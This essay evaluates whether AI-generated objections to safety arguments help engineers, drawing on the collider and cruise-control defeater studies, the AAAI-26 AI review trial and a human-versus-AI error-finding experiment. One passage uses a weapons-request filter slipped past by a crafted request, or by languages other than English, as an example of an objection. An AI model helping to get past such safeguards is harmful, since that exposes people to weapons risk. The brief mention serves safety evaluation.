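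In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a human reached similar results later the same week. The AI's attack was new to the published record, so it was still a discovery, but if that person had not seen it, people were only days from finding it themselves.

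Most objections to safety arguments lack both of these advantages. No program can accept or reject the objection that a drone's test pilots were more skilled than its customers will be. There is also usually no public record of the best objection so far and its score, because developers keep many safety cases and hazard logs confidential.

The closest equivalent is an objection that comes with a demonstration. Suppose the developer of an AI model claims that a filter blocks requests for help with making weapons. A reviewer who finds a request that gets through can prove it in minutes, and the developer can check its log of known failures to see if this one is new. A reviewer who objects that the developer tested the filter only in English has weaker proof until someone tries the same requests in other languages.

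## Whether the findings improve the safety argument

An objection can be valid and new without making a system safer. Ten of the defeaters in the collider's assurance case went beyond anything in CERN's public documents, but Critical Systems Labs (2024), which employed most of the analysts who wrote the case, reported that the work had revealed only gaps in the public documentation and no previously unknown vulnerabilities. The case was still useful because it recorded why CERN's experts had trusted the protection system for nearly 15 years. It also showed dependencies between subsystems, which particularly interested those experts.

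Some valid objections are minor, such as one about a mislabelled diagram that nobody uses in operation. Others already have an answer in the design, like the doubt about damage to the collider's signal loop. An objection can also take more effort to investigate than it is worth. For example, a reviewer may correctly point out that nobody has tested the drone's battery after five years of use, but the test would take five years and the operator may replace the batteries every two.

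An AI-generated objection that repeats an expert's can be very useful if it comes early and costs little. The collider analysts spent nine weeks reading documents and writing. If an AI system had produced half of their defeaters on the first afternoon, it would have added nothing to the finished list, but it might have saved the analysts some of those weeks. Early objections are also easier to act on. An engineer can replace an inaccurate battery monitor in an hour while the drone is still being designed, but the company needs a recall once it has sold a thousand drones. Even a late repeat can help an engineer who had noticed a problem but wasn't sure it justified a redesign, provided that the AI system hadn't seen the engineer's notes.

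### What engineers did with AI-generated defeaters

The most direct evidence about usefulness comes from *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2024), the study that produced the 171 GPT-4 defeaters. Viger, Murphy and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to help engineers find defeaters, an idea proposed earlier in *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, and tried it on the collider and cruise control cases. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

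Viger's *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025), a later talk with the same title, reports that about 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, although the reviewers who rated them often disagreed. About 5% contained hallucinations beyond repair, meaning that they were completely irrelevant or incoherent. If all these percentages refer to the 171 defeaters, about 120 of them made some sense but were not confirmed by the developers, so a low hallucination rate is a poor guide to usefulness.

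Two examples in the talk show that a true objection can offer little. The first is that some unconsidered factor in the cruise control case might undermine one of its claims, which is probably true but useless. The second is that the case doesn't consider whether the cruise control can cope with incorrect sensor inputs. This objection includes the specific claim that could be undermined, so an engineer can check it.

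Some of the people who wrote the collider case also wrote the AI study, so the 25% figure is not an independent assessment. They were judging criticisms of their own argument made by their own tool, and may have been too generous to the tool or too protective of the argument. Critical Systems Labs has since added defeater generation to Socrates, its assurance case software.

In the second part of the study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases. They found its suggestions clear, concise and easy to review, and considered the tool especially useful as a sanity check after a first pass. They added about 32% of the suggestions to their cases. This may be higher than the earlier 25% because they were still building their arguments, and an unfinished argument has more gaps to point out.

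Viger also reports that people alone identified about 23% of the defeaters in this user study and the model alone about 30%, but the talk doesn't include the counts behind these percentages. If both are shares of the combined list, people and the model both found the other 47%. People then found 70% of the combined list, and the model lengthened the people's list by about 43%. If 23% is instead a share of the people's defeaters and 30% a share of the model's, the model lengthened the people's list by about a third.

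Either would be a substantial addition if the extra defeaters were valid. The 32% and the 30% may be so close because the practitioners added nearly every suggestion they hadn't thought of and rejected the rest as repeats. But the percentages are also consistent with the practitioners having rejected many of the model's original suggestions.

Adding a defeater to a case does not show that the defeater is valid, because the engineers may later refute it. The phrase "reasonable doubts or errors" covers both questions that have good answers and mistakes that someone has to fix. An engineer may accept a weak suggestion because writing it down is easier than arguing about it, or reject a sound one because the case already covers it. Researchers would learn more by following each accepted defeater until the engineers had resolved it.

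### What reviewers and authors said at AAAI-26

AAAI, a major AI conference, ran a much larger trial in peer review. It gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues surveyed the authors, the reviewers and the senior committee members who oversee decisions in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews.

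| Statement about the AI review | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | Reviewers and senior members | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught | Reviewers and senior members | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Reviewers and senior members | 13.8% | 55.6% |
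| It raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

Nearly half of the reviewers and senior members said the AI review raised a concern that people would struggle to find, but fewer than one in seven changed their view of the paper. The concerns may have been minor. Respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones on a five-point scale for identifying technical errors, but also thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. In written comments, they complained most often that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

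A serious concern can also leave a verdict unchanged if the reviewer already wanted to reject the paper. Safety arguments are different, because a drone's developers have to repair every fatal flaw before it can fly.

The system's final reviews left out some important points that it had found earlier. When Biswas and colleagues ran it on papers with planted errors, the stage that assessed a paper's significance caught 53% of the errors about significance, but the final reviews included only 45%.

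The survey can't show how many of the AI reviews' points were correct, because it collected opinions about whole reviews. It also asked people to guess what a human reviewer would have caught. People chose whether to respond, and the 575 author responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Everyone knew which review came from an AI system, and authors may have found it easier to like a review that couldn't recommend rejection. Every paper in full review got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

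### Measures proposed for medical devices

Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, propose measuring usefulness more directly. They describe a system that would suggest hazards, risk controls and safety claims for medical devices and link each suggestion to its source documents. An expert would then accept, reject, edit, merge or split it. The researchers plan to build and test the system but have no results yet. Their main measures are:

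- **coverage**, the share of items in an expert's reference analysis that the system finds;
- **correctness**, the share of its suggestions that experts judge to be right;
- **relevance**, the share that concern the device function and the safety method in question;
- **review effort**, the time experts need to deal with the suggestions;
- **usefulness**, the experts' opinion of whether the system helped them to identify, check or update safety material.

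Gangopadhyay and colleagues would also count duplicates and unsupported claims. They would measure coverage as recall against the reference analysis, but experts would judge correctness, so a valid suggestion would earn credit even if the reference analysis lacked it. They describe the reference analyses as baselines rather than perfect ground truth, and want any disagreements between experts recorded. They would not consider the system successful just because it generated more hazards.

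In one of their examples, a software change alters how quickly an infusion pump, which delivers medication at a controlled rate, warns of a blocked line. The system suggests that a late alarm could leave a patient with too little medication. The safety file already covers blockages, so the expert merges the suggestion with the existing entry. But the change has added a new cause of underdosing and affects the evidence from earlier alarm tests. An evaluator who counted only new hazards might dismiss the suggestion as a duplicate, although the team can use it to identify which tests to look at again.

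None of the proposed measures gives serious problems extra weight, so a system could score well by finding many small ones. The planned test compares a model with only a prompt, a model that can retrieve documents, and the full system. This could show which set-up works best, but not whether engineers do better with AI than without it.

### Whether false objections only cause excess caution

Viger argues that hallucinated defeaters lead to excess caution but not to safety problems, because they create false doubt rather than false confidence. An engineer who investigates an imaginary flaw finds nothing and carries on. The talk's contrasting example is a model that tells an engineer that a car's automatic braking is safe at night because of its infrared sensors, when the car has none. If the engineer believed this, they might release an unsafe car.

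This is right about a single false objection that someone investigates properly, but large numbers of them take time away from other work. The developers left about 128 of the 171 defeaters unconfirmed. If each took 20 minutes to dismiss, that would take about 43 hours, more than a working week, away from looking for real flaws.

The AI output is worth reading only if it leads the analyst to more serious flaws than they could have found in the same time without it. Suppose an analyst working alone finds *r* serious flaws an hour and needs *c* hours to check each AI suggestion. While checking one suggestion, the analyst could have found *rc* flaws. So more than a share *rc* of the suggestions must be valid, serious objections that the analyst would not have found anyway.

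For an analyst who finds one serious flaw every two hours and checks a suggestion in 15 minutes, the threshold is 0.5 flaws per hour × 0.25 hours, or 12.5%. If engineers confirm 25% of the suggestions, more than half of the confirmed ones must be serious and new to the analyst for the output to be worth reading. The threshold falls as the analyst runs out of ideas. Once the next flaw would take ten hours to find, the threshold is only 2.5%. This may be why the practitioners liked the tool best after a first pass.

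False objections can cause danger as well as delay. A reviewer who has dismissed 15 bad objections in a row may not read the sixteenth carefully. Developers may also respond to an imaginary flaw by changing something that worked. For example, according to Viger and colleagues' study, the collider normally dumps its beam during a three-microsecond gap between particles. If a dump misses that gap, some particles can leave their proper path, and absorbers have to protect the machine. If engineers added another dump trigger to fix a nonexistent fault, the extra dumps would give the timing more chances to fail.

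Weak objections can create the false confidence that looking for objections is meant to prevent. On Goodenough and colleagues' scale, a team that refutes 40 imaginary doubts along with six real ones can report 46|46, which looks more thorough than 6|6 even though the argument is no stronger. A team may also conclude from a long list of weak objections that there are no strong ones.

### Comparing analysts with and without AI

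Better evidence would come from an experiment that gave analysts different kinds of help, including the checklist that Graydon and Lehman suggested as an alternative to AI. They also point out that supervising a model is a different task from searching for flaws, that nobody knows how well people supervise models, and that automation may tempt people to think less than the task requires.

Social scientists ran a similar experiment in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further checks. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to work through ChatGPT without reading the paper or code themselves. An error counted as major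 if it could affect the claims the paper tested.

| Teams | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|
| Human only (33 teams) | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted (35 teams) | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led (35 teams) | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The human-only teams' lead over the AI-assisted teams in major errors is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), but the difference in minor errors is not. Combining the two kinds would have reduced the lead from 0.96 errors per team to 0.56.

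The AI-assisted teams may have relied too much on ChatGPT, but the evidence for this is weak. Among these teams, those that used it less found fewer errors, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also found no evidence that the AI-assisted teams reported more false errors. All the teams worked in 2024 with models that OpenAI has since replaced, so the results don't show how much current systems would help or hinder.

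For safety arguments, researchers could randomly assign analysts to work alone, with a checklist or with an AI system, and also run the AI system by itself. They would need unpublished cases with serious planted flaws, because without them a low score could mean either poor reviewing or a sound argument. The collider analysts, for example, would score zero for 91.9 days of work if only previously unknown vulnerabilities counted. The checklist should come from other cases, so that nobody can tailor it to the planted flaws. Blind judges would assess everything else the analysts and the AI system raised.

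The main score would be

serious valid defeaters / (hours spent searching + hours spent checking).

Checking has to include the time spent on false objections. This matters most when the AI system works alone, because its search takes up no expert time. These are invented results for one case, with two assumptions about how long an expert needs to check each finding:

| | Search hours | Findings to check | Serious valid defeaters | Per hour, 15 minutes per check | Per hour, 5 minutes per check |
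|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Analyst with checklist | 8 | 16 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Analyst with AI | 8 | 28 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| AI alone | 0 | 60 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If a check takes 15 minutes, the analyst with a checklist has the best rate and the AI system alone has the worst. If it takes five minutes, the AI system alone has the best rate. Researchers therefore have to measure how long checks take, which will depend partly on how well each finding cites its evidence.

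They should also report the number of serious defeaters as well as the rate. With five-minute checks, the AI system alone has the best rate, but it finds only half as many serious defeaters as the analyst with AI. Using the AI system alone might be good enough for a drone that films weddings, but for a nuclear plant, finding one more serious defeater would justify many extra hours.

The researchers could test whether analysts think less for themselves when they have AI by collecting a first list from everyone after four hours, before the AI group sees any AI output. If the AI group's first lists are worse than the other group's, its members may have made less effort because they expected help. The analysts working alone would spend the remaining four hours on a second unaided pass, so the researchers could compare what the AI system adds after a first pass with what four more hours of human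 work adds.

The user study's eight practitioners would be too few for such an experiment. Brodeur and colleagues had more than 30 teams in each group and detected a difference of more than two to one, so detecting a smaller difference would probably require more teams. Experienced safety analysts are scarce, but each could review several cases under different conditions. The unaided reviews would have to come first, because analysts would remember a checklist after using it. Some analysts would therefore have to work unaided throughout, to separate the effect of the tools from that of practice.
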